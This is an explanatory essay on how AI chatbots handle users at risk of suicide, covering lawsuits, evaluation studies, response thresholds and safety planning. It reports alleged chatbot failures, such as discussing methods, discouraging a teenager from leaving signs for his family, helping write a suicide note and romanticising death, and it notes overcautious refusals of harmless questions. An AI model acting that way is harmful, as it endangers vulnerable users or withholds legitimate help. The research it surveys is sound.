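An assistant can also make an attempt more dangerous by answering a practical question. The Raines allege that ChatGPT answered such questions for months, and that it kept discussing methods even after Adam uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts. If so, the photographs showed one of the strongest known predictors of another attempt, and ChatGPT should have responded far more cautiously after receiving them.

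The most disturbing allegation in the complaint is that Adam wanted to leave evidence of his preparations in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to. ChatGPT allegedly suggested that their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him. If the quotation is fair, the assistant argued against a way he had proposed for his family to rescue him.

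Reiley makes a milder charge. The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* quotes an essay in which she wrote that Harry "catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst". ChatGPT did tell Sophie to seek professional help, but she already had a therapist and needed help being honest with that therapist.

An assistant can avoid this failure without reporting anyone. It can keep a user's confidence and still ask who else knows, what the user fears would happen if they told someone, and whether they would like help deciding what to say. A user who is afraid of being kept in hospital could work out with the assistant what to tell a doctor first.

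People can also underreact at a later stage. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), families suing over Tumbler Ridge allege that OpenAI's public relations officials overrode its safety team's recommendation to tell the authorities. OpenAI disputes this.

### Failure in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline number when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. The company also admitted that its software had sometimes failed to block dangerous replies because it rated them as less serious than they were.

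Long conversations would be risky even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose an assistant handles 99% of dangerous requests correctly (an invented figure) and its errors are independent. The chance that it handles 100 such requests correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so a user who makes 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. With 200 requests, the chance is 87%. If the error rate also rises during the conversation, as OpenAI described, a failure becomes likely much sooner.

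Many of the users in most danger may return to the subject again and again. An assistant that treats each request as new gives them another chance to get a harmful response every time. Sophie got her note on the third request. An assistant would be safer if an earlier refusal made the next one more likely, and if a repeated request prompted it to ask what had changed.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working on safeguards that would hold up in long conversations and carry over from one chat to the next. In a newer lawsuit, Charbel Habib alleges that in March and April 2026 ChatGPT drew his 15-year-old son Mathias into dark philosophical discussions, romanticised death after he expressed suicidal thoughts, and helped him schedule social media posts to appear after he died. No court has tested these allegations, but if they are accurate, serious failures of this kind continued for at least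 seven months after OpenAI acknowledged the problem.

### Why withholding dangerous details can save lives

The best evidence that an assistant should refuse to give details of methods comes from measures that made a deadly method harder to use. In the early 1960s, the gas piped into British homes was poisonous, and it accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually replaced it with a safer gas. Annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975 (Clarke and Mayhew, *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, 1988). Other changes could have contributed, but suicide was becoming more common in most of Europe at the time, and deaths by other methods in Britain did not rise enough to offset the fall.

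A study of the Israeli army suggests that even a short delay can matter. In 2006 the army stopped letting many soldiers take their guns home at weekends. Lubin, Werbeloff and colleagues (2010) found in *Decrease in suicide rates after a change of policy reducing access to firearms in adolescents* that the suicide rate among soldiers then fell by 40%, mostly because fewer of them shot themselves at weekends. The rate on weekdays, when soldiers still had their guns, did not change significantly, though it should have risen if soldiers had merely postponed their suicides.

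Severe suicidal episodes often last only an hour or two, so a person who can't find a method quickly may no longer want one by the time they do. Some people switch to another method, but it is often less deadly. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed 90 studies and estimated that up to 2% of people who had harmed themselves died by suicide within a year, and somewhat more than 5% after nine years.

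The evidence about information is weaker than the evidence about physical objects. Marzuk and colleagues (1993) studied suicides in New York City after a bestselling book gave instructions. Deaths by a method the book recommended roughly quadrupled in the following year, but the total number of suicides did not rise significantly. Instructions can evidently change how people attempt suicide. More people would die if this led them to switch to a deadlier method, but any such effect in this study was too small to detect.

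A user can also find much of the same information elsewhere, but searching takes longer, and a web page can't answer follow-up questions or adapt its instructions to what the reader has at home. Withholding details would most help someone who has just decided to act and has not settled on a method, and would do little for the woman who already has one.

Withholding details has a great advantage over most other responses because it doesn't depend on predicting who will act. The new gas reached about 49 million people, and about 2,000 fewer of them, or one in 24,000, died by suicide each year. Nobody had to identify those 2,000 people, and everyone else lost almost nothing. Likewise, an assistant can refuse exact details to everyone, including novelists.

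Some people need facts about dangerous substances. A parent whose toddler has swallowed tablets needs to know at once that this could be an emergency and whom to call. An assistant can provide that information without explaining how to make a dose more deadly. Nurses and pharmacists who need more detail have professional references.

### Whether a death outweighs any number of false alarms

Death is permanent, while most people get over an unnecessary phone call or an embarrassing conversation. This may seem to imply that an assistant should always choose the strongest response, because saving one life would make up for any number of false alarms.

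That conclusion needs two further assumptions. The first is that the stronger response lowers the chance of death for the person in danger, since even an infinitely valuable life gives no reason to do something that wouldn't save it. The second is that the response does little harm to everyone else who gets it. If it raises their risk of death even slightly, people could die under either response, and those deaths have to be counted.

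Take the earlier figures of 63 flagged users for each one about to attempt suicide, and 38 attempts for each death. Suppose that a response would prevent half of the attempts it was meant to prevent:

1. For every 63 users who get it, the response prevents half an attempt, which saves 1/76 of a life on average.
2. The other 62 users get the response needlessly. If it raises the risk of death for each of them by an amount *h*, it costs 62 × *h* lives.
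3. The two are equal when *h* is 1 in 4,712.

A response that raised each of the other users' risk of death by more than about 1 in 4,700 would therefore cause more deaths than it prevented. If the attempt were certain to be fatal, the limit would be 1 in 124. Involuntary admission raised the risk of death for borderline patients in Allegheny County by about 1 in 100, which is above both limits, though it might harm most flagged users less. Any risk added by a direct question or a refusal to describe methods should be far below both limits.

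This calculation counts only deaths, and it allows a response to carry more risk when an assistant has better evidence that a user is in danger. If one in three flagged users were about to make an attempt that was certain to be fatal, the response would be worthwhile as long as it raised each of the other two users' risk of death by less than 25 percentage points. A user who states a plan, the means and an intention to act tonight may justify a response that would be reckless if used with everyone who sounds hopeless.

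The permanence of death is also a reason to avoid responses that cut off later chances to help. If the assistant asks the widower about his thoughts and he turns out to be in more danger than he seemed, it can still do more, but if it ends the chat or frightens him into silence, it may never find out that he is in danger.

ChatGPT could have asked Sophie whether she had a plan, helped her tell her therapist, and refused her third request for a note as it had refused the first two. These steps would not have required it to predict what she would do, and they would have done little harm if she had never been in danger. Nobody can say whether a police visit would have saved her or taught her to hide her thoughts from the chatbot too. Even an alert to a relative would have been possible only if she had agreed to one, and alerts to parents have failed in tests.

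## How well assistants tell the cases apart

OpenAI has replaced the versions of ChatGPT that Sophie Rottenberg and Adam Raine used. Researchers test how newer assistants treat people in danger by writing or simulating messages, sending them to many models and grading the replies. Most current models detect explicit suicidal language, but they are worse at judging how serious it is, and they often don't reply well even when they detect it.

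### The first tests, in 2025

In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had rated the questions from very low to very high risk. The chatbots' answers largely fitted these ratings at both ends of the scale. For questions in between, McBain found "significant variability" across levels of risk and between chatbots, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*.

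The chatbots were also too cautious with some questions and not cautious enough with others. Saltz and Leibowicz report that Gemini would not answer a question about how many Americans die by suicide each year, and that ChatGPT gave no direct answer when asked for the best online resources for suicidal thoughts. Yet ChatGPT and Claude tended to answer questions about how lethal different methods are.

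The clinicians rated questions without knowing who might be asking them. A question about suicide statistics could come from a nursing student or a woman who has decided to end her life tonight. The study therefore shows which information chatbots withheld, but not whether they could tell such people apart.

For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in whole conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, in an order that varied between clients. After every reply, the participant recorded whether the model had named the danger, shown empathy, encouraged the client to contact someone, given a specific resource and invited the client to keep talking.

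In the first turn of a conversation, the model had an 85% chance of acknowledging past self-injury but a 27% chance of acknowledging past suicidal thoughts. Across all 829 replies, it almost always showed empathy, but it gave a specific resource in 41% and invited the client to say more in 14%. As clients disclosed more, the model became more likely to mention the danger and less likely to invite them to talk about it. After a message about self-injury, an invitation was about a sixth as likely in the seventh turn as in the first.

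This test covered only one fairly weak model, and only one person graded each reply. It is also uncertain whether inviting more conversation is right. An earlier test of six models used the same five criteria and found that only Claude and Grok 3 regularly invited users to continue. Sentio University's report on that test, *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, concedes that stopping the conversation and insisting on human help might be more responsible, and calls for research on which approach reduces risk.

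### Grading severity

Developers often look for suicidal messages with moderation software that scores each text for categories such as self-harm, and they set the score above which it flags a text. Krishnan and colleagues used their 516 Reddit posts and four tiers (Indicator, Ideation, Behavior and Attempt) to test whether such scores could also show how serious a post is.

The study measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a method finds most of the posts that belong in a category and includes few others. OpenAI's moderation software scored 0.860 at separating the two upper tiers from the two lower ones. That is only modestly better than the 0.79 it would have scored by putting every post in the upper tiers, where 335 of the 516 posts belonged.

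The moderation software averaged 0.395 when sorting posts into all four tiers, while random guessing would have scored 0.238. Many of its errors overstated the risk. It put 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the Attempt tier, which calls for an emergency response.

Language models did better when Krishnan and colleagues gave them a psychiatrist's definitions of the tiers. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 0.562. It chose the right tier for 59% of posts and was within one tier for 89%. Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model, scored 0.520 at about seven times the cost. Every method did worst on the Ideation tier, where the widower belongs, and none scored above 0.33 on it.

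The moderation software did much worse on 405 single sentences written by a clinician. Its score for separating the upper and lower tiers fell from 0.86 to between 0.40 and 0.43, because it rated many mild statements as severe. The language models' ratings matched the clinician's on these sentences more closely than they had matched the psychiatrist's on the Reddit posts. People often send assistants short messages, so moderation software may overrate severity more in chats than its results on long posts suggest.

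The comparison favours the language models, because the same psychiatrist defined the tiers, graded all the posts and wrote the models' instructions. The moderation software had no such instructions, and its makers did not design it to grade severity. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They tested only how models classify a post, which is a different skill from answering the person who wrote it.

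### Recognising risk and responding well

If assistants reply poorly only because they miss the danger, pointing it out should help. Goel and colleagues tested this on eight models, most of them small, using about 3,200 social media posts from collections about suicide and self-harm. Each model answered the posts under four conditions: with nothing added, with labels describing the suicidal or self-harm content, with a response protocol written with clinicians, and with both the labels and the protocol. Another language model checked every reply for 29 possible faults, including ignoring the person's distress, giving false information and agreeing with harmful beliefs.

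The labels made the models more willing to engage. Llama-3.1-8B avoided engaging with 12.9% of the Reddit posts without labels and 1.2% with them. But its share of replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. On the Reddit posts, replies became significantly worse in four of the eight models and significantly better in none. In some of the new faults, the models overreacted by recommending escalation where it was inappropriate or offering irrelevant resources.

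The protocol worked much better than the labels. Alone, it significantly reduced the share of faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, and with both the protocol and the labels, only 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts were faulty. The protocol has three levels of concern, and at the lowest, the model is meant to respond with empathy and avoid needless escalation. Guidance on what to do evidently helped the models more than information on what a post was about.

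Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. Software labeled the Reddit posts by looking for themes such as loneliness and feeling like a burden, so the labels were a poor substitute for a clinician's view of the danger. The same research team also supplied both the protocol and the list of faults, so models that followed the protocol were likely to do well on the list.

#### Companion apps and general assistants

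Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, compared how assistants respond to people who have suicidal thoughts without a plan and people who have an explicit plan. A language model played six such people, including a teenage boy and an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each with four general assistants and two companion apps. The apps, Replika and Character.AI, offer users an artificial friend or character. Another model, GPT-5.4, marked each reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as glorifying suicide, minimising the problem or supplying instructions.

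The share of conversations with at least five instances of these behaviours was 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, 17% for GPT-5.5, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77% for Replika, 82.5% for Grok 4.3, and between 85% and 92.5% for the three Character.AI characters. One of the worst of the three characters was called Therapist. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, so its problem was mostly how it responded.

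A good assistant should become more careful when a user moves from having thoughts to having a plan. GPT-5.5 did, and its share fell from 23% to 10%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika averaged six harmful behaviours per conversation with users who had no plan and 18 with users who had one.

The Character.AI characters also seemed to detect risk less often at the planning stage, where they fully recognised it in 17–28% of conversations, down from 62–88%. But Liao and colleagues counted a reply as recognising the risk only if it matched the seriousness of what the user had said. A character that responded to a wish to be dead and to a plan with the same sympathy would score lower on the plan, even if it had detected the greater risk. The low figures may therefore reflect failures to adjust the reply as much as failures to detect the risk.

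GPT-5.4 did all the marking. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours but not how GPT-5.4 applied them. The differences between products are large enough that modest marking errors would probably not reverse them, though the exact percentages are less certain.

#### The research behind TIME's story

In October, Nix (2026) reported in TIME's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 25 models with matching results, run by Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI.

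Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. For each one, they revised and added to a model's draft list of criteria for a good reply, and weighted the criteria by importance. Three language models then graded the tested models' replies. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. The median model almost never moralised and rarely suggested anything harmful, but it met only 46% of the criteria for calming the user down.

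The finding in TIME's story concerns conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of these, the model missed at least one resource that the clinicians had asked for. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missing resource and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. If that sample is typical, the models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations where they had recognised the crisis. The usual fault was incomplete or generic advice, which is less alarming than TIME's summary suggests.

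The models scored about the same however great the danger was. Their average score ranged only from 70.0%, when the user was planning suicide or self-harm, to 71.9%, when the user was already acting. One model sometimes returned no text, probably because of a safety filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

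The ranking partly reflects the length of the models' replies. A longer reply is more likely to include each item on a list, but someone in crisis may not read it all. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply was 747 words, more than twice the median for all the models, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh.

To investigate why models left things out, Rein and colleagues also showed each of 22 models one of its own replies that had missed a criterion, alongside a reply that met it, and asked which was better to send. For 85% of the lost marks, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when shown the criterion, but had not preferred that reply. Some models argued that leaving out the resource had been right. The models and clinicians may therefore disagree about what makes a good reply, and the experiment can't show which of them are correct.

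#### Indirect signs

Assistants do worse when users don't state their suicidal thoughts. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, an American nonprofit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. Transluce found that new models are far less likely than old ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most will still help write a farewell note when the user's distress should be apparent. ChatGPT made this mistake when it helped Sophie Rottenberg with her note.

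The company mpathic tested six major models with 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians and found a similar weakness. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble with signs that were subtle or emerged slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) also found that every model they tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly and relied on formulaic replies.

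### What assistants do when a user declines help

Assistants have become very consistent at recommending outside help in their first replies. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a 2025 study using simulated teenagers, in which general assistants failed to refer users to appropriate resources in about a quarter of conversations and companion chatbots failed more often. By September 2026, the 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested nearly always recommended outside help in their first reply. The two studies used different messages, so comparing them doesn't measure progress precisely.

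This consistency also means the first reply hardly differs between users. Someone who wishes never to wake up and someone ready to die today both get a referral. Nepal and colleagues looked for differences later in the conversation by having a scripted user decline the referral. If the chatbot recommended help again, the user declined again, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history.

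The chatbots now behaved very differently from one another. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always kept recommending it through all ten. Most chatbots treated a user who stated an intent differently from one who expressed a passive wish to be dead, but mainly after the change of subject. A statement of intent then multiplied the odds that a chatbot would bring up outside help again by about ten, whereas during the refusals it had made the chatbots persist for only 1.26 more, on average.

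Nepal and colleagues compared older and newer versions of five chatbots and found that the newer version persisted less in every case. Persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two chatbots. The drop could be a step backwards, or developers may have decided that repeating a phone number annoys people without helping them. The test doesn't show which, and Nepal and colleagues say that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

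Persistence is also a poor measure of concern. The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the subject changed. However, the least persistent chatbots tended to present themselves as the user's support, which might make a lonely person less likely to turn to anyone else.

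Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help after a user had refused it, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from getting it. Repeating a helpline number does not help a user who is refusing because they are afraid of being kept in hospital.

### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI published its own results in October 2025, in the post that gave the 0.15% estimate. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's "desired behaviors" 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.

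"Compliance" here means that OpenAI's automated grader judged a reply to fit the company's guidelines on how ChatGPT should respond. Mental health experts advised on the guidelines, but OpenAI decided their content and ran the grader. OpenAI also deliberately chose hard conversations for the test, so 9% is not the failure rate across all of ChatGPT's conversations about suicide. The 91% figure also doesn't mean that nine out of ten replies would help the person reading them. Clinicians don't fully agree on what a good reply is, so a different panel might have wanted different guidelines.

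In March 2026, clinicians, people who had been suicidal and staff from AI companies met for a workshop at OpenAI's offices. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants broadly agreed it is not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics.

In 2026 OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation into later ones. These could help ChatGPT interpret the message about the dog by showing whether the sender was in despair last week. But if a summary recorded a novelist's dialogue as a warning sign, ChatGPT might misread her next few chats too. Even an accurate summary can go out of date within hours, so a useful one would have to record when each sign appeared.

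The largest outside tests, by Nepal and colleagues and by Rein and colleagues, can't show whether the summaries work. Both teams sent their messages directly to the models rather than through the ChatGPT app, where such features operate.

### Whether the tests penalise overreaction

An assistant that gave every distressed user a helpline number and urged them to get help at once would do well on several of these tests, even though it would not distinguish users about to act from those only expressing thoughts.

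| Test | What earns a good result | Whether overreacting costs marks |
|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues (RAND) | Answering low-risk questions and declining high-risk ones | Yes, for declining harmless questions |
| Judd and colleagues | Five supportive behaviours | No |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Choosing the same tier as a psychiatrist | Yes, for choosing too high a tier |
| Goel and colleagues | Avoiding 29 faults | Partly, because needless escalation is a fault |
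| Liao and colleagues | Avoiding nine harmful behaviours | Hardly, because needless escalation is not one of them |
| Nepal and colleagues | No set standard, only a count of repeated referrals | No |
| Rein and colleagues | Meeting the clinicians' criteria | Partly, for moralising |
| OpenAI | Following the company's guidelines | Unclear |

Judd and colleagues' test is the clearest example. Every message disclosed a risk factor, and models scored higher on all five criteria by doing more. One of the risk factors was a stressful event such as losing a job, so the student's failed exam might have qualified. A model that told her it was worried about suicide and gave her a crisis line would not have scored lower for it.

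Rein and colleagues' criteria are more balanced, but 714 of the 718 conversations have at least one criterion about resources, so a reply without a referral would nearly always lose marks. Some users in the 21 conversations about grief and the 40 about fear of death might need only a sympathetic answer. None of the 23 categories is devoted to obsessions, so the test would probably not show whether a model frightens the father who is afraid to bathe his daughter.

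The tests also focus mostly on suicide and self-harm. Rein and colleagues include uncontrolled anger, but none of the tests measures whether an assistant can tell the warehouse worker's fantasy from a plan to attack someone. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have to make that distinction before they call the police, and no comparable public evidence shows how well the companies' software makes it.

A better test would use pairs of conversations that end with the same words. For example, "I can't do this anymore" could follow a complaint about an exam in one and a goodbye to a sister in the other. An assistant would get a mark only if it answered both well. An assistant that sent everyone to a helpline would score zero on 50 such pairs, but it might get full marks on a test with only the 50 people in danger. Some pairs should also lack any clue, so that the only good response is to ask what the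 person means.

### Simulated users and expert opinion

Simulation lets researchers send the same message to 25 models without putting anyone in danger, but it also removes much of what makes a conversation difficult. The simulated user in Nepal and colleagues' study declined help in the same words every time, whatever the chatbot had just written. In Rein and colleagues' longer conversations, clinicians had written all the user's messages in advance, so no reply could calm the user or make things worse. Krishnan and colleagues and Goel and colleagues used real people's posts, but these were written for a forum, and people may write differently to an assistant.

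Researchers have no real outcomes to check against, so they rely on expert opinion, and experts agree about some things much more than others. Rein and colleagues' three clinicians agreed well on whether a reply contained a resource. They agreed less on whether it had recognised the user's distress, giving the same verdict in 75% of cases. When they rated the safety of each reply in a conversation separately, their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of about 0.03), and Rein and colleagues dropped those ratings. A model can't reliably meet a standard that clinicians apply so differently.

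None of these tests measured what users did afterwards, so they cannot show that a high score prevents attempts or that a low score causes them. This matters most for referrals, which count as good on nearly every test of replies. If referrals rarely lead anyone to seek help, which the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues does not rule out, a model could improve on most of these tests without making a suicidal user any safer.

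## Choosing a response in proportion to the risk

Even an assistant that never misread a message would need a rule for choosing its response. For each possible response, a developer can ask how likely an attempt must be before that response does more good than harm. A rule based on whether the person is about to act would work poorly, because the answer is nearly always "probably not", which would rule out a kind question as well as a police visit.

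### One threshold for each response

Let *p* be the chance that the user is about to act, *B* the net benefit of a response to someone who is, and *H* its harm to someone who is not. On average, the response does *p* × *B* of good and (1 − *p*) × *H* of harm. The good is greater when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Different responses can have very different thresholds. All the values in these two examples are invented, and one point equals the annoyance of an unnecessary question.

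- A direct question about suicide costs someone who is not in danger 1 point. It is worth 10,000 points to someone who is, because it may lead them to accept help. The threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%.
- A police call costs someone who is not in danger 10,000 points in fear, humiliation and lost trust. It is worth 30,000 points to someone who is. The threshold is 10,000/40,000, or 25%.

Suppose the chance of a suicide attempt in the next day or two is one in 50,000 for the student, once she has explained about her exam, one in 3,000 for the widower, and one in two for the woman who has chosen tonight. The student is below both thresholds, so the assistant can talk to her about the exam. The widower is above the threshold for asking a question but far below the one for calling the police. The woman is above both. Responding to all three in the same way would be wrong for at least two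 of them.

The hypothetical detector that was right about 1.6% of the people it flagged would justify asking each of them a question, but not calling the police. At that rate, a call would be worthwhile only if *B* were more than 62 times *H*.

If *B* is zero or negative, no value of *p* justifies the response. A police call about a user whose location nobody knows has a *B* of about zero, since the officers have nowhere to go. Ending the chat with someone who is about to act probably has a negative *B*, because it leaves them alone. If so, the more certain the assistant is that the user is in danger, the more reason it has to keep the chat open. A response that also helps people who are not in danger, such as listening, is worth giving to everyone, whatever the value of *p*.

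The formula compares a response only with doing nothing, but a drastic response should also be better than milder ones. Suppose persuading the woman to phone a crisis line would give her 25,000 of the 30,000 points and do almost no harm to a safe user. Calling the police would then add only 5,000 points, so its threshold would rise from 25% to 10,000/15,000, or 67%.

Nobody has measured *B* and *H* for most of what an assistant can do, and people will disagree about how many awkward conversations are as bad as one night in hospital. The formula won't settle that, but it makes people say which number they disagree about and stops them from defending a police visit with an argument that only supports asking the person a question.

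### Why asking comes first

A question asks little of the user, and the answer changes *p*. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100,000 people send "I can't do this anymore" as their first message, and that 50 of them are about to attempt suicide. The assistant asks all of them whether they are thinking about killing themselves and whether they have a plan. Thirty of the 50 say they have a plan for tonight, and so do 270 people who will not act.

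1. Before the question, the chance for each sender is 50 in 100,000, or one in 2,000.
2. Among the 300 who report a plan, it is 30 in 300, or one in ten.
3. Among the other 99,700, it is 20 in 99,700, or about one in 5,000.

The answers to one question have raised the chance 200-fold for some people and more than halved it for the rest. A chance of one in ten is still below the invented threshold for involving the police, but answers to further questions about means and timing could raise or lower it. The question missed the 20 people who hid their plans, so the assistant would have to find another way to notice them.

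*Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* provides some evidence that asking directly about suicidal thoughts is informative. Researchers trained software to estimate from people's written answers how much mental health support they needed. The software was fairly accurate, but it tended to miss suicidal thoughts until the researchers added an explicit question about them. Part of the improvement came from the study's design, because the software was measured against the judgements of therapists who had just assessed the same people for suicidality.

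#### Whether the question can do harm

*Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* concludes from the evidence that talking about suicide often reduces distress and suicidal thoughts rather than increasing risk. In one small study it cites, 17 of 20 patients with bipolar disorder said they had not found the subject distressing. Many people nonetheless worry that asking about suicide could put the idea into someone's head. In a 2015 survey cited in the same review, 65% of the research ethics committee members who responded were concerned that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

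*Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) reviewed 13 papers, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. A 2018 meta-analysis by Blades and colleagues found a small decrease.

The best-known test is a randomised trial by Gould and colleagues in American high schools, which *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* summarises. Some students got a survey with questions about suicide and others got one without. Those who saw the questions were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts. Among students already at high risk, such as those with depression or a past attempt, those who saw the questions were less distressed and less suicidal than those who didn't. Gould's team surveyed the students again only two days later, so the trial is better evidence against a quick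 effect than a slow one.

These results justify a very small *H* when a person or a form asks a question once, but they support it less well when an assistant repeats the question every evening. The father who fears his own thoughts about his daughter might take each repetition as new evidence that he is dangerous. A question can also prolong a chat without yielding any information. Platformer criticised a sample reply that OpenAI published for users who prefer ChatGPT to people, because the reply ended by asking what makes conversations with ChatGPT feel better.

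#### How to word it

The question "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" invites the answer no. In *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017) analysed video of British psychiatric appointments and found that clinicians phrased about three-quarters of their questions this way. Patients were more likely to deny suicidal thoughts when asked like this.

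*Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* (McCabe, Bergen and colleagues, 2023) examined 46 emergency department assessments. Patients disclosed self-harm or thoughts of it in answer to 8% of questions that invited a no and 65% of those that invited a yes. Clinicians may phrase a question negatively when they already expect a no, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Patients gave fuller and more ambivalent answers to open questions than to yes-or-no questions, and they struggled when clinicians asked them to guarantee their safety.

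An assistant can follow this advice more easily than a tired doctor can. It should ask about suicide by name, without hinting at the answer it hopes for, and ask what the person is thinking now without demanding a promise about the future.

### A sample conversation

Suppose a user writes, "I can't do this anymore." The assistant answers, "That sounds exhausting. What's happened?" The user replies, "Failed again. I just want everything to stop." The user could still be venting, but the message is ambiguous enough to justify asking directly about suicide. The assistant writes, "I'm sorry, that's a rotten result after so much work. When you say you want everything to stop, are you thinking about killing yourself?"

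If the sender is the student, she might reply, "God, no. I mean the exams. I can't face a fourth go." The assistant can take her at her word for now and reply, "Thanks for telling me. Do you want to complain about it for a bit, or work out what happens with the resit?" It doesn't give a helpline number, because nothing she has written suggests she needs one. If she wrote a week later that she had stopped making plans beyond results day, the assistant would ask again.

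Another sender might answer the same question with "Yes. Tonight. I know how." The assistant writes, "Thank you for telling me. Let's get you through tonight. Can you move away from anything you might use, and call a crisis line while we're talking?" It gives the local number and asks who could come and sit with the sender. If the sender is afraid to call, it asks what they are afraid of and offers to help word a text to a friend. If they have already hurt themselves or are about to, it tells them to call the emergency number at once. It keeps replying and never claims to have alerted anyone.

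Neither ending required the assistant to predict anything from the first message.

### Safety planning

The friend on the sofa and the distance from anything dangerous both come from the safety plan that Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed. *A Suicide Prevention Intervention for Emerging Adult Sexual and Gender Minority Groups* lists its six steps:

1. Recognise the warning signs that a crisis is coming.
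2. Use coping strategies that need nobody else, such as going for a run.
3. Seek out people or places that provide distraction.
4. Ask friends or family for help.
5. Contact professionals or a crisis service.
6. Make the surroundings safer by reducing access to dangerous means.

The widower's plan might start with the hour after dinner, when the house is quietest, then list a walk, the café where people know him, and his daughter's number. He could write it tonight and use it on a much worse night. It suits thoughts that rise and fall within hours, because nobody has to predict when they will get worse.

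In the main study, Stanley, Brown and colleagues compared American veterans who got a safety plan and follow-up phone calls after an emergency visit with veterans at other hospitals who got the usual care. Over six months, about 3% of the first group and 5% of the second showed suicidal behaviour, a difference of roughly one person in 44. According to *Exploring the experiences of mental health professionals*, the first group was also more than twice as likely to engage with mental health services.

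The study was not randomised, so the hospitals may have differed in other ways. Bryan and colleagues (2017) did randomise 97 American soldiers, either to write a similar crisis response plan or to promise not to harm themselves. About 5% of those with a plan attempted suicide within six months, compared with 19% of those who made the promise. The gap is large, but it rests on a handful of attempts. In *SAFETEL*, O'Connor, Smillie and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised pilot of Stanley and Brown's plan with telephone follow-up. They designed it to test whether a full trial was feasible and whether patients would accept the treatment, so it can't show whether the plan prevents attempts.

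An assistant could help someone write all six steps of a safety plan in twenty minutes, but it would have more difficulty with the follow-up calls, because most assistants wait for the user to write first. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a review, found that safety planning appeared to work better with follow-up calls, referrals or other continuing care than alone. Until someone tests plans written with an assistant, developers should not assume that they work as well as plans backed by continuing care.

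### How crisis lines limit rescue without consent

Crisis lines have dealt with the hardest part of this problem for decades. Their counsellors often talk to strangers who may be about to die, and can sometimes send help that the caller doesn't want.

*Association of Access to Crisis Intervention Teams With County Sociodemographic Characteristics* gives estimates that staff can handle about 80% of crisis calls by phone and that 10% to 20% need someone to respond in person. That person can be a mental health worker instead of a police officer. According to the 988 crisis line, fewer than 2% of its calls lead to a dispatch of emergency services.

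Under 988's rules for imminent risk, counsellors are supposed to try the least invasive response first and involve the caller in whatever happens, for instance by agreeing that a friend will come over. They may send emergency services without consent only if the caller is unwilling or unable to take steps to stay safe and an attempt seems likely without help. Gould and colleagues (2016) studied 491 callers whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk, and found that counsellors gained the caller's cooperation in about three-quarters of cases and sent help without it in about a quarter.

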